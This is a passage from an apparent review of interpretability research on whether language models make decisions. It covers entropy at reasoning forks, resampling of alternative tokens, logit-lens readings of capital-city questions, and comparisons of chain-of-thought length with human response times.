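*ARES* points out that "but" and "however" may have very low entropy even at important turns in the reasoning. For example, a model that has just calculated that a fence is −3 metres long may be almost certain to write "but" next. This is compatible with the high average entropy that Wang and colleagues found for "however", because an average over many appearances can be high even if the entropy is low in some of them.

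High entropy often comes from punctuation and function words. *ARES* therefore averages entropy over a window of consecutive tokens, assuming that uncertainty about the reasoning spans more tokens than uncertainty about these tokens does. Windows of 4 to 8 tokens detected reasoning-critical tokens better than single tokens did, while windows of 16 to 32 included too many predictable tokens. The score measures agreement with labels marking which tokens are critical, not whether a different token would have changed the answer.

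*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* measures uncertainty across the whole chain of thought, using features such as its slope from beginning to end. Across five models and two sets of problems, these features predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of up to .807 (.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Uncertainty can evidently help predict errors even if no single token is a decision.

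Researchers also disagree about what a cluster of uncertain tokens means. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, found a similarly lopsided distribution in 45.9 million tokens, with the least uncertain 60 per cent adding almost nothing to the total entropy. They interpret a burst of high-entropy transition words as overthinking, a sign that the model has left the right path, whereas other researchers see deliberation. The paper's method responds to such a burst by stopping the reasoning and making the model answer.

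If a model decides only at its uncertain tokens, removing the more predictable parts of a chain of thought should do little harm. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* reports that 80 per cent of low-entropy steps could be removed without significantly reducing accuracy, while removing random or high-entropy steps severely reduced it. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (July 2026) found no such advantage to removing low-entropy text in six models. The experimenters deleted sentences from finished chains of thought and made the models answer from what was left. When they removed at least half of the text in a test of gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, keeping random sentences preserved 78 to 90 per cent of the original accuracy, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for high-entropy sentences and 40 to 79 per cent for low-entropy ones.

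When the experimenters selected single tokens instead of sentences, keeping the low-entropy ones did beat random selection, but only in mathematics. They attributed this to numbers, which carry much of a solution's content but tend to have low entropy because few tokens can fill the place of a digit. A predictable token can therefore be essential to the answer. The same study reviews earlier work and finds "no consensus on what entropy really captures". Papers disagree about whether high-entropy tokens are forks in the reasoning or noise, and whether low-entropy tokens carry meaning or only grammar.

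### Resampling from each alternative

A more direct way to separate forks from wording is to make the model take each alternative and see what answers it reaches. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) calls this Forking Paths Analysis. The model first writes one complete response, the base path. At each token of this path, the researchers list the alternatives that had a probability of at least 5 per cent, substitute each one for the original token, and have the model write 30 continuations from there. The continuations must be sampled, because greedy decoding would give only one per alternative.

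A second language model extracts the final answer from every continuation, which gives a distribution of answers for each alternative. These distributions should be about the same if the alternatives are only different wordings, but they differ at a fork. Their average, weighted by the probability of each alternative, is the distribution of answers at that position. A statistical model then checks for change points, where the averaged distribution shifts abruptly along the base path.

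Bigelow and colleagues applied this method to GPT-3.5, an older model, on 30 questions from each of seven tasks, using about a million tokens per response. They found at least one change point in 27 and 30 per cent of questions from two sets of mathematics problems. Across the seven tasks, the proportion ranged from zero for a task about coin flips to 63 per cent for one that involved joining the last letters of four names. When there was no change point, the model had usually favoured a single answer throughout.

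One question required the model to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Up to token 34, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. The model then wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin", and nearly all the probability shifted to Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. Other forks were harder to recognise. In a problem about electricity use, the most likely answer was $3,528 if an opening bracket followed the words "weekly consumption" and $504 if the word "by" followed them instead. The bracket only introduced information that the solution did not need, so a reader looking for decisions would probably have overlooked it.

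A change point shows only what happened along the path the model wrote, so Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the probability of completing a response without sampling an alternative token that would greatly change the distribution of answers. The averages for the seven tasks ranged from .13 to .33. Even the coin-flip task, which had no change points, averaged .20. Most of these alternatives were individually unlikely, but the chance of sampling at least one grew over the response.

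Resampling measures a token's effect on the answer, but it doesn't show whether the model represented the alternatives beforehand. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked for such representations in the activations of Llama-3.2 3B, a small model. In one problem, a book sold for 27.50 makes a 10 per cent profit, and the model has to find the percentage profit or loss at 25.75. The book cost 25, so the answer is a 3 per cent profit, but on the base path the model wrote that it would calculate the "loss" and ended with a 3 per cent loss.

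To steer the model towards the correct answer, the researchers averaged its activations over 500 responses that reached that answer and over 500 that did not. They subtracted the second average from the first, then added the difference to the model's activations from a given token onwards. Steering worked fairly well until the model wrote "loss", and almost never afterwards. Across the tokens of this response, steering success had a correlation of .57 with the probability that the model would have reached the correct answer without steering, with both on logarithmic scales.

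In another experiment, on ten problems, Zur and colleagues trained a probe on Llama's activations at each token to predict the distribution of its answers. They trained a second probe to do the same from the activations of a different model, Gemma-2 2B, as it processed the same text. The average error was .11 with Llama's activations and .19 with Gemma's, compared with .85 for always predicting the most common answer. Most of the relevant information was therefore in the text itself, but Llama's activations seem to have contained some additional information about its answers. The training and test tokens came from the same responses, so both probes may have benefited from similar distributions at neighbouring tokens.

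This evidence comes closer than token entropy to meeting the four working tests. The alternatives in the book problem were rival answers, the word "loss" was a plausible commitment point, and altering the activations before that word changed the output. But the steering experiments covered only four examples, all with one small model. They also did not test whether the probability of "loss" would change if the problem gave a better reason for it.

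### How much information a token carries

The distributions obtained by resampling can also provide a measure of how much each token matters. The information that a token carries about the answer is the answer entropy before the token minus the expected answer entropy after it:

Iₜ = Uₜ₋₁ − Σ p(w) Uₜ(w)

Here Uₜ₋₁ is the answer entropy before token t, p(w) is the probability that token t is w, and Uₜ(w) is the answer entropy if it is. The sum runs over all possible tokens w.

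Suppose a model is equally likely to end with answer A or answer B, so the answer entropy is 1 bit. Its next word is either "so" or "thus", each with probability 0.5, and the two answers remain equally likely after either word. The answer entropy is still 1 bit, so the word carries 0 bits of information about the answer.

Next the model writes "add" or "multiply", again with a probability of .5 each. After "add", answer A has a probability of .95. After "multiply", it has a probability of .05. In both cases the answer entropy is now

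−.95 log₂ .95 − .05 log₂ .05 ≈ .29

so this word carries 1 − .29 = .71 bits. The token entropy was 1 bit and the logit margin was 0 for both pairs of words, yet only "add" and "multiply" had anything to do with the answer.

The remaining .29 bits have to come from later tokens, for example if the model makes a slip in the arithmetic. In general, let U₀ be the answer entropy before the first token. After the last token, n, the answer is known and Uₙ is zero. The expected information from each token is the expected fall in answer entropy at that token, so the intermediate terms cancel:

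E[I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ] = (U₀ − E[U₁]) + (E[U₁] − E[U₂]) + … + (E[Uₙ₋₁] − E[Uₙ]) = U₀

In the example, 0 + .71 + .29 = 1 bit, the initial answer entropy.

E here means an average over all the texts the model might write, so the answer entropy can rise in a single text without contradicting the rule. Suppose answer A has a probability of .9 and answer B has a probability of .1, for an answer entropy of .47 bits. The next token makes A certain with a probability of .8 and leaves A and B equally likely with a probability of .2. In the second case the answer entropy rises to 1 bit, but its expected value over both cases falls to .2 bits, so the token carries .27 bits of information about the answer.

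The rule limits how much information the forks found by Wang and colleagues can contain about the answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the answer entropy can't exceed log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, if the model keeps to that range. If a fifth of the tokens in a 10,000-token response have entropies above 0.97 bits, their entropies add up to more than 1,900 bits. On average, at most 10 of those bits can be information about the answer. The rest must concern wording, the order of the steps, or different methods that lead to the same answer. A choice between two valid methods might still be a decision, and researchers could study it by grouping the continuations by method instead of by answer.

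Measuring small amounts of information takes many samples. With two equally likely alternatives, two possible answers and 30 continuations for each alternative, chance differences between the samples inflate the estimate by about .01 bits on average, even when the token carries no information about the answer. Over 200 such tokens, the error adds up to more than 2 bits, twice the entire answer entropy in the example, so anyone summing these estimates would have to correct for it.

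### Picking, choosing and the random draw

Even a token that carries .71 bits may not be a decision by the model. The network gives neither "add" nor "multiply" a higher probability, so the random draw settles which word appears. High entropy may therefore mark a choice made by the sampler rather than the model. The information calculation strengthens this objection, because with the prompt and the network fixed, the answers differ only because of the random draws. The initial answer entropy therefore measures how much the answer depends on all the draws together, and the .71 bits are the share that depends on this one.

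Bigelow and colleagues found a clear case in a physics question. The model wrote an equation that gave the correct answer, 8.9. But when it stated the answer, the first digit was 9 with probability .54 and 8 with probability .29. The base path continued with the wrong answer, 9.8, though another draw could have produced the correct digit.

In "Picking and Choosing" (*Social Research*, 1978), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser examined what people do when they are indifferent between options, a state that formal theories of choice usually include only to complete a ranking of preferences. Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing* that people choose when differences in their preferences determine what they take, and pick when they are indifferent and have no reason to take one option over another. A shopper might choose soup over cereal but pick one of two identical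 cans.

Writing "so" instead of "thus" resembles picking a can. Writing "add" instead of "multiply" is different, because the two lead to different answers and at most one is right. Someone who can't tell which operation to use is not indifferent like the shopper. Their situation is closer to the hard cases in *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025), where the agent has reasons for each option but weighing them doesn't settle which to take. They may also simply not know which operation is right. Two tokens with probabilities of .5 each are compatible with indifference, a hard case, or ignorance.

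It isn't clear that the model picks at all. *The Concept of Picking* distinguishes picking, in which an agent who has run out of reasons falls back on "a causal process unrelated to reasons", from using a formal lottery such as a coin toss. Sampling looks more like a lottery, since the random number comes from outside the network. But a person who tosses a coin has usually resolved to follow the result, while a language model's sampling rule is set by the developer or user.

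The best reply to the objection is that reasons can still affect the result of a random draw. Suppose rewording a problem to make addition clearly appropriate raises the probability of "add" from .5 to .9. A random number still determines which word appears, but the reasons for addition have made "add" much more likely. Under the definition used here, deciding requires that what favours an alternative affects the selection, but it need not guarantee it. Human choices are noisy too. In the drift diffusion example, noise caused the wrong choice on 12 per cent of trials, but this is no reason to deny that the person was deciding.

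The model can also respond to a draw afterward, because it computes the next token from text that now includes the selected one. If it starts to multiply and the result makes no sense, it can go back and add instead. The draw would then be one noisy step in a longer process, like a random step in the running total of evidence.

This part of the reply is weaker for the tokens that matter most. If the model reliably corrected a bad draw, the answers would be about the same after either word, and the word would carry almost no information. So the model usually does not undo the effect of a word that carries .71 bits. Bigelow and colleagues compare a language model with a person who says "hole" by accident when telling a story about a hotel. The person is unlikely to change the story to fit the mistake, but the model might. They suggest that people usually have some plan before they speak, whereas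 language models "truly decide what to say next on the fly". This contrast may be too sharp, because Llama's activations in the book problem did contain some information about the answers it might reach.

The evidence is mixed on whether the probabilities at a fork reflect reasons. The comparison by Akgül and colleagues suggests that training can raise the probability of tokens that lead to correct answers, so the probabilities need not be arbitrary. But the wrong digit in the physics question may have been more likely because 9.8 is the familiar figure for gravity on Earth. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three examples from school mathematics in which word frequency seems to have changed which token the model chose. The experimenters weakened a component of Llama-3.2-3B's activations that favours common tokens. In one problem, the unmodified model wrote a comma after "There are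 4 friends" and then left out the birthday host. With the component weakened, it wrote "invited" instead, included the host and reached the correct answer.

The model used greedy decoding in these examples, so removing random sampling does not ensure that a relevant reason determines the branch. The paper presents the three cases as illustrations, not as a causal analysis of the forks. A more systematic experiment would alter only the fact that makes one operation correct and measure how much the probabilities of "add" and "multiply" change.

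## Capital-city questions read layer by layer

While computing the probabilities for one token, a language model could lean towards one answer in its lower layers and another in its upper ones, and the final probabilities would not reveal the change. *Linking forward-pass dynamics in Transformers and real-time human processing* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) looked for such reversals by treating the layers as moments in time. This approach had some precedent in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like* (Kuribayashi, 2025), which found that earlier layers corresponded more closely to fast measures of human reading, such as how long the eyes rest on a word, and later layers to slower measures, such as a brain response called the N400.

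### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

Each layer adds its result to the activations it receives, so the activations keep the same format all the way up. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes advantage of this. It takes the step that normally converts the top layer's activations into token probabilities and applies it to an earlier layer:

pₗ = softmax(Norm(hₗ) W)

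Here hₗ stands for the activations after layer l, Norm rescales them, and W is the matrix that turns them into logits. At the top layer, the result is the model's real output. At lower layers, it is what the output would be if the remaining layers added nothing.

The remaining layers do add something, though, and a model may store information differently in its middle layers than in its last ones. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the logit lens gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In two other models, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the last token the model had read. The lens also systematically favoured some tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average token probabilities differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits, compared with 0.0068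 bits between the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model.

This bias matters to anyone who wants to describe the layers as steps in a decision. If a rational person could predict which way their beliefs would move, they would already have moved them. The logit lens's errors do run in a predictable direction, so Belrose and colleagues warn against interpreting its readings as beliefs that respond to new evidence.

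Their alternative, the tuned lens, first translates each layer's activations into the format of the top layer:

TunedLens(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

Each layer has its own matrix Aₗ and vector bₗ. The researchers train them to make the reading match the model's final output as closely as possible, while leaving the model unchanged. The predictions were much less biased. When the researchers erased directions in the activations of one layer of Pythia 410M, those that most affected the tuned lens also tended to have the largest effect on the model's output (a rank correlation of .89).

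Belrose and colleagues also used the lens to measure difficulty. They defined a question's prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top prediction stops changing. Pythia 12B tended to learn questions with greater prediction depth later in training. The correlation was positive on all 11 tasks, but ranged from .16 to .66.

### Chicago before Springfield

"The capital of Illinois is" has a correct continuation, Springfield, and a tempting one, Chicago. At each layer, the logit lens gives a margin between them:

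mₗ = ln pₗ(Springfield) − ln pₗ(Chicago)

Hu and colleagues calculated two quantities from these margins. The change of mind is the largest lead that the wrong answer has at any layer, or zero if it never leads. The time to decision is the first layer from which the correct answer stays ahead until the end:

change of mind = max(0, −minₗ mₗ)

time to decision = min{l : mₖ > 0 for every k ≥ l}

(The paper prints "max" in its formula for the time to decision, but its description calls for the earliest such layer.)

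Suppose a model has five layers, with margins of −0.5, −2, −0.5, 1 and 2.5. Chicago's largest lead is 2, at the second layer, so the change of mind is 2. Springfield leads from the fourth layer onwards, so the time to decision is 4. For another state, the margins might be 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, which gives a change of mind of 0 and a time to decision of 1. In both cases the final margin is 2.5, which makes the correct capital about 12 times as likely as its rival, so the output doesn't show which question involved a reversal.

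The first quantity indicates a change in preference only if the margin later turns positive, because a model that favours Chicago at every layer also scores above zero.

Hu and colleagues tested 18 language models, ranging from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama-3.1 with 405 billion. They also tested two vision models. The questions came from six domains.

| Domain | Example | Correct answer and rival | Human measures |
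|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling capitals | The capital of Illinois is | Springfield, Chicago | Accuracy, response time, typing |
| Recognising capitals | The same, with both cities named first | Springfield, Chicago | Accuracy, response time |
| Animal categories | A whale is a type of | mammal, fish | Accuracy, response time, mouse movements |
| Gender | A member of some profession is somebody's grandmother, and is therefore a | woman, man | None |
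| Syllogisms | An argument whose logic may conflict with common beliefs | valid, invalid (or the reverse) | Accuracy, response time |
| Object recognition | A distorted picture of a dog | dog, no particular rival | Accuracy, response time |

The capital-city questions covered 42 countries and American states where a better-known city competes with the capital, and 20 without such a competitor. In most of the text domains, models settled on the correct answer later when there was a competitor. They also tended to shift more between answers when there was one, except on the gender questions and the syllogisms. In *Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass*, Hu and Franke had earlier seen a similar order on puzzles designed to test cognitive reflection, where early layers favored the tempting answer even when the model ended with the correct one.

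Mid-sized models showed the largest reversals. Perhaps the smallest models often fail to switch from the tempting answer to the right one, while the largest find the right one sooner, but the experiment didn't test this. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, the later version of the paper, concludes in its abstract that larger models do not always process questions in a more human-like way.

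### Comparing layers with human hesitation

People can hesitate over the capital of Illinois too, so Hu and colleagues asked whether the layers predict which questions people find hard. Final margins already predict this to some extent. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave people and models the same logic problems. One task was to complete a sentence beginning "If puddles are bigger than seas", either with the logical conclusion that seas are smaller than puddles or with the true statement that seas are bigger. Another was to judge whether syllogisms were valid.

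Lampinen and colleagues measured the margin between each model's two most probable answers, corrected for how likely each answer was to begin with. Margins were smaller on problems that people answered more slowly, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy and the type of problem. The relationship was clear for the sentence completions (t = −3.39) but barely significant for the syllogisms (t = −2.03).

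It did not appear in a third task, the Wason selection task, where participants see four cards and choose which to turn over to check a rule. People who spent longer on the cards were more accurate, so their response times may have reflected useful work more than an even split between answers.

Hu and colleagues wanted to know whether the layers add anything to such final measures. For the capital-city questions, 56 people typed their answers and another 41 chose between two cities. The researchers recorded the first group's keystrokes, including how often they pressed backspace, as signs of uncertainty. The animal data came from an earlier experiment in which 108 people moved a mouse towards one of two categories. A hand that curves towards "fish" before reaching "mammal" suggests that the person was drawn to both answers, somewhat as the swerving hands did in the moving-dots experiment.

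The researchers first predicted each human measure from the entropy and margin of the model's final output and the probability and rank it gave the correct answer. Adding one measure taken across the layers, such as the sum of the entropies or the layer at which the margin rose most, improved the predictions in many cases. Layer measures also added information when the initial predictions used readings from the middle layer instead of the last.

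In the main analysis of Llama-2 7B, how highly the model ranked the correct capital across its layers was among the best additional predictors of whether people could recall it. When people chose between two capitals, measures that compared the correct answer with the alternative improved predictions more. Hu and colleagues had expected this, because someone who can see both names needs only to compare them. This difference between the tasks makes it less likely that the layer measures only track general difficulty.

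The syllogisms gave weaker results. All three Llama-2 models performed at about chance, and none of the layer measures improved predictions for the 13B version. For the 70B version, some improved predictions of response time but not of accuracy. In the vision experiments, the sum of the entropies was the most useful measure for the larger model, improving predictions of human accuracy in 94 per cent of comparisons and of response time in 71 per cent. Entropy is easier to interpret there because the model can choose among only 16 kinds of object, whereas a language model may spread its probability over many ways to begin a sentence.

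To check the logit lens, Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison with the tuned lens for the models that had one. The layer measures predicted human data about equally well with either lens. This makes the predictive results more credible, but it doesn't show whether the reversals are the same with both.

The statistics may also overstate how reliable the link with human behaviour is. In the Llama-2 analyses of capitals and animals, the regressions allowed for differences between participants but not between questions, of which there were only 42 on capitals and 19 on animals. If a layer measure happened to be high for a few questions that everyone found hard, the regressions would treat the many responses to those questions as independent evidence. Hu and colleagues describe the result as predicting human behaviour, not yet explaining it.

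### Layers that widen or narrow the candidates

The margin follows two answers chosen in advance. Entropy-Lens, the method of Ali and colleagues, instead applies the logit lens at every layer and calculates the entropy over the whole vocabulary. The change from one layer to the next is

ΔHₗ = Hₗ − Hₗ₋₁

A rise counts as expansion of the candidate set and a fall as pruning.

To justify these terms, Ali and colleagues compared changes in entropy with changes in the number of candidate tokens and found rank correlations of .74 to .88 in four models. Both quantities are calculated from the same probabilities, so a strong correlation is not surprising. The correlation shows that entropy is a reasonable summary of the readings, but not that the model treats the tokens as options.

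How entropy changed across layers depended on the model family. In GPT models, it started high and gradually fell. In Llama models, it started low, rose to a long plateau and fell near the last layers. Small and large models from the same family had similar profiles when the researchers rescaled the layers to the same total depth. The profiles also differed by task, and a simple classifier could use them to tell whether a model was continuing a story, counting the story's words or identifying its subject. But low entropy in Llama's first layers doesn't necessarily mean that the model has only a few candidate words, because the logit lens is least reliable in early layers.

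To test whether expansion and pruning matter, Ali and colleagues skipped selected layers while the models answered multiple-choice questions. In the Llama models, skipping only the layer with the largest rise in entropy reduced accuracy to chance. In three of the four Gemma models, skipping expansion layers did more harm than skipping pruning layers. In the fourth, a 2B model trained to follow instructions, pruning layers mattered more. Because these experiments change the model, they provide better evidence than readings alone. But skipping a layer removes everything it does. If the layer that raises entropy also does other work that every question requires, accuracy would collapse even if widening the range of possible answers didn't matter.

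Entropy also can't detect the reversal that Hu and colleagues looked for, because it stays the same when two tokens swap probabilities. If a middle layer gives Chicago a probability of .88 and Springfield .12, and the last layer reverses these probabilities, the entropy is .53 bits at both layers.

### Was Chicago ever a candidate?

An early lead for Chicago could reflect competition, but it could also come from word frequency. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens on four models and found that early predictions were mostly common words. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75 per cent of the top predictions at the first layer, but only about a third at the last. Across the models, about 60 to 80 per cent of early top predictions changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues explain that early layers have taken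 in little of the context, so a common word is the best guess.

The rival answers were typically the largest cities in their states or countries, and their names are probably more common than the capitals' names. Chicago might therefore be more probable than Springfield before the model has made much use of the word "Illinois". Hu and colleagues also recorded predictions after the words "The capital" alone, which helps to show which answers are more probable when no place is named, but they left these readings out of their statistical analyses.

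Reversals among multiple-choice letters may mean even less. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) applied the logit lens to four models and found that the order of the options fluctuated in the lower layers, where the leading option was correct about as often as chance. Accuracy then jumped at one layer. For a Qwen model answering commonsense questions, it rose from 26 to 87 per cent at layer 25, and the order changed little afterwards. Each model's jump came at or near the same layer on most datasets, whatever the subject. This suggests that the depth at which an answer becomes readable depends partly on how the network handles the format. But the researchers located the layer from averages over 100 questions, which can hide earlier or later decisions on individual questions.

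There is better evidence that models gather candidate answers before choosing one. Gupta and colleagues took activations from Pythia-6.9B while it was judging whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted them at the same layer while it was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a late one. The switch happened at about the depth where the tuned lens showed the valid options becoming the model's top-ranked predictions.

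This intervention supports the alternatives test for a set of permitted answers, but it doesn't show that the leading option at a given layer is the model's provisional choice. On the sentiment task, the model favoured "positive" on average until the last layer, which looks more like a default than a judgement about each text.

Hu and colleagues' results partly meet the tests of sensitivity and commitment. A competing answer delayed the decision, and the time to decision identifies a commitment point within a single token, although this point can be identified only in retrospect. However, questions with and without a competitor differ in other ways, such as how familiar the places are. A stricter test of sensitivity would keep the question the same and change only the evidence for one answer.

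It is harder to establish whether Chicago had any causal role, because a word can be readable in a model's activations without affecting its output. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) asked the small model Gemma-3-4B-it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used a newer method, the Jacobian lens, which estimates how activations at a given layer affect later output on average. They found "Texas" in the activations at two positions, the word "Dallas" and the last word of the prompt.

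Replacing Texas with California at the word "Dallas" changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento. Similar replacements produced the new capital in 92 per cent of cases for American states and 98 per cent for countries. At the last word of the prompt, just before the model answered, replacements produced the new capital in at most 8 per cent of cases for states and 22 per cent for countries. In the Dallas example, the later replacement made the model answer "California", so it changed the output without leading the model to work out another capital.

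Chicago differs from Texas because it is a rival answer rather than a step towards the answer. But the logit lens reads Chicago at the same last position, where the model may represent it only because the city is closely associated with Illinois. If Chicago really competes with Springfield, weakening Chicago's representation in the middle layers should increase Springfield's final margin more than weakening an unrelated city's does.

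## Reasoning length compared with human response times

A reasoning model can write a hundred tokens before one answer and ten thousand before another. Each token takes another pass through the network, so the length of a chain of thought roughly measures how much computation came before the answer. A single token has no comparable counterpart to response time. If models write most on the questions that take people longest, a longer chain of thought might be a sign of deliberation, as a longer response time might be in people.

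De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, found such a match. They gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 problems from seven tasks and compared the number of tokens in its chains of thought with the time people had taken. They then repeated the comparison with five other reasoning models. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, later reused six of the tasks, with these human data:

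| Task | Problems | People |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, in digits and in words (two tasks) | 168 | 60 |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 |
| Judging whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 |
| Working out how things are related | 84 | 310 |
| Intuitive judgements about causes in short stories | 144 | 58 |

The seventh task consisted of visual puzzles from a collection called ARC, which people answer by filling in a grid.

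Within a task, the problems that took people longer tended to get longer chains of thought. The average correlation was .57, which means that length accounts for about a third of the variation in response times between problems of the same kind. Across tasks, average length and average time had a correlation of .97. That figure comes from only seven averages, so the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about .80 to above .99, and it mostly reflects large differences between kinds of task, such as sums and stories. MIT News reported that the problems requiring the most processing from models are "the very same problems" that people need time for, which describes the results across tasks much better than the results for individual problems.

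### Three letters and three replies

In 2026 *PNAS*, which had published the study, printed three critical letters and a reply to each. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) argue in one letter, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, that reasoning length may be a learned habit. Developers train reasoning models on data that pair harder problems with longer demonstrations, so a model could write more on problems that look hard without needing the extra text.

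To test this, the researchers ran gpt-oss-120b on six of the tasks. They either removed its chain of thought or varied its length by setting the model's effort to low, medium or high. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six tasks. The model also wrote about as much when adding single-digit numbers as when adding double-digit numbers, although people took longer over the double-digit sums. The accuracy result is good evidence that the model could solve many of these problems without writing out its reasoning. It is weaker evidence about the match between reasoning length and human response times, because a person can also spend time on a problem without changing the answer.

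In their reply, de Varda and colleagues defend a link between chains of thought and accuracy, and examine what makes a sum hard. As Hu and Wang present the argument, even a trivial sum gets some minimum amount of text, and length grows with complexity from there. Hu and Wang checked this with four features of a sum: whether it involves subtraction, requires carrying a digit, has three numbers instead of two, or uses two-digit numbers. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the harder sums got longer chains of thought. But the 48 results come from repeating 16 comparisons at three effort settings, which barely affected length in arithmetic, so the 48 results are far from independent.

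A sum with three numbers also gives a model more to copy out and add. Carrying is more informative because it makes a sum harder without making it longer. It reliably slowed people down when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words. gpt-oss-120b showed a similar pattern, but the smaller gpt-oss-20b did not. This resemblance between people and the larger model is tentative, because finding a significant effect in only one format doesn't establish that the formats differ.

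Some evidence suggests that models don't simply copy the lengths of their demonstrations. Hu and Wang summarise an earlier experiment on smaller models trained to imitate a larger model's chains of thought, which is how developers usually make smaller reasoning models. This training reduced the average correlation with human times from .64 to .34, although the smaller models still wrote long chains of thought. If imitation were enough to produce the match, it should have preserved more of it. Reinforcement learning could still have given the larger models a habit of their own.

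In another letter, Yueqing Hu (of Hu and Wang) suggests that the reasoning text may be "performative scaffolding", which influences what the model writes next without showing the computation behind the answer. Palod, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) had already trained transformers from scratch to test whether length reflects difficulty, and in *Performative Thinking?* they described the correlation as brittle. On some tasks, models can even benefit from meaningless filler tokens, which give the network extra passes.

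De Varda and colleagues reply that the length of a chain of thought can measure how much thinking a problem takes, even if the text doesn't faithfully describe the reasoning. People may describe their reasoning inaccurately when they think aloud, but they still spent that time reasoning. Filler tokens also show that the number of tokens can matter when their content does not. This is a sound defence of length as a measure of the amount of thinking, but it is less useful for identifying decisions. If the text need not show the computation, a model may discuss two answers at length without having compared them, and it may also compare answers that it never mentions.

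Dujmović, in the earliest of the three letters, argues that similar behaviour does not imply a similar mechanism. A bird and a car both take longer over a longer journey, but only the bird flaps its wings. The reply accepts this and places the match at what cognitive scientists call the rational level, which concerns how a system ought to use limited resources, rather than at the level of the steps it carries out. On this view, people and models put more work into the same problems because those problems require more from any solver. This leaves open whether either solves a problem by weighing alternatives.

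### An effort setting that hardly changed the length

Hu and Wang tested whether the match depends on reasoning effort by running gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on the six tasks in the table. One hypothesis was that more effort would improve the match. Another was that medium effort would work best, because a model might reason too little at low effort and too much at high effort.

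Neither happened. The correlation stayed at about .51 on average within tasks and about .89 across tasks at every setting. The three Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, were between .41 and .43, so the results were a little more than twice as likely if effort made no difference than if it did. By the usual standards, this is inconclusive.

A more basic problem, which Hu and Wang raise before giving their results, is that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative if the setting failed to change the length. In arithmetic, the chains of thought were about equally long at low and high effort. On the consistency and relational problems, their length changed more, but only slightly compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting caps length and that training determines how a model distributes its tokens below the cap. This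 is plausible, but they did not try a limit tight enough to test it, and they recommend more extreme limits for future work.

Even a setting that changed the length a great deal could leave the correlation alone. The researchers correlated the logarithm of length with the logarithm of human time. If high effort multiplied every length L by the same factor c, then

ln(cL) = ln c + ln L

and adding the same constant to every value does not affect a correlation. Doubling all the chains of thought would therefore produce exactly the same match. To find out whether effort matters, an experimenter would have to see whether it lengthens some problems more than others. Hu and Wang also argue that a coincidence would be unlikely to survive an intervention, but surviving this one required very little.

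### Explanations with no formal clues

In some tasks, a model could recognise difficulty from a problem's form. Syllogisms containing "some A are not B" tend to be harder than those containing "all A are B", so a model might learn to write more for the first kind. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, therefore used abductive problems, which ask for the best explanation of some facts. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the later observation is "They had to make it seem like part of the act." The two possible explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone and that Alec's phone rang during a performance. The phone is the better explanation, but the grammar doesn't show this or how hard it is to see.

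Arthur had 120 people each answer 40 of 160 such problems. Longer problems took them longer to read, with a correlation of .67 between length and response time, so all the comparisons with models controlled for problem length. The correlation between token counts and human response times for the seven reasoning models ranged from .23 for Qwen3-32B to .55 for gpt-oss-120b. People and models also tended to fail on the same problems. People were right 82.5 per cent of the time on problems DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8 per cent of the time on those it got wrong.

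These results make it less likely that the match depends on recognising logical forms, although a model may still pick up difficulty from a story's content. They don't show that the match depends on reasoning training. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary language model R1 was built on, had a correlation of .20 when asked to think step by step, which was not significantly different from R1's .33.

Arthur also found that the length of any one chain of thought is partly random. When gpt-oss-20b answered every problem 25 times with random sampling, the average length of its chains of thought correlated at .55 with human times, compared with .41 for a single answer using greedy decoding. Variation in length between runs, a plausible sign of wavering, did not help predict human times once the average was known.

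Arthur also varied the effort setting on gpt-oss-20b. The correlation with human response times was .34 at low effort and .30 at high effort, which was not a significant difference. But on the third of the problems that people found hardest, accuracy rose from 54 per cent at low effort to 69 per cent at high effort. This qualifies Vankov and colleagues' result, since extra effort can help when a problem is hard enough to leave room for improvement. However, the setting may change how the model reasons as well as how much it writes, so we can't attribute the gain to length alone.

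### When people give up and models carry on

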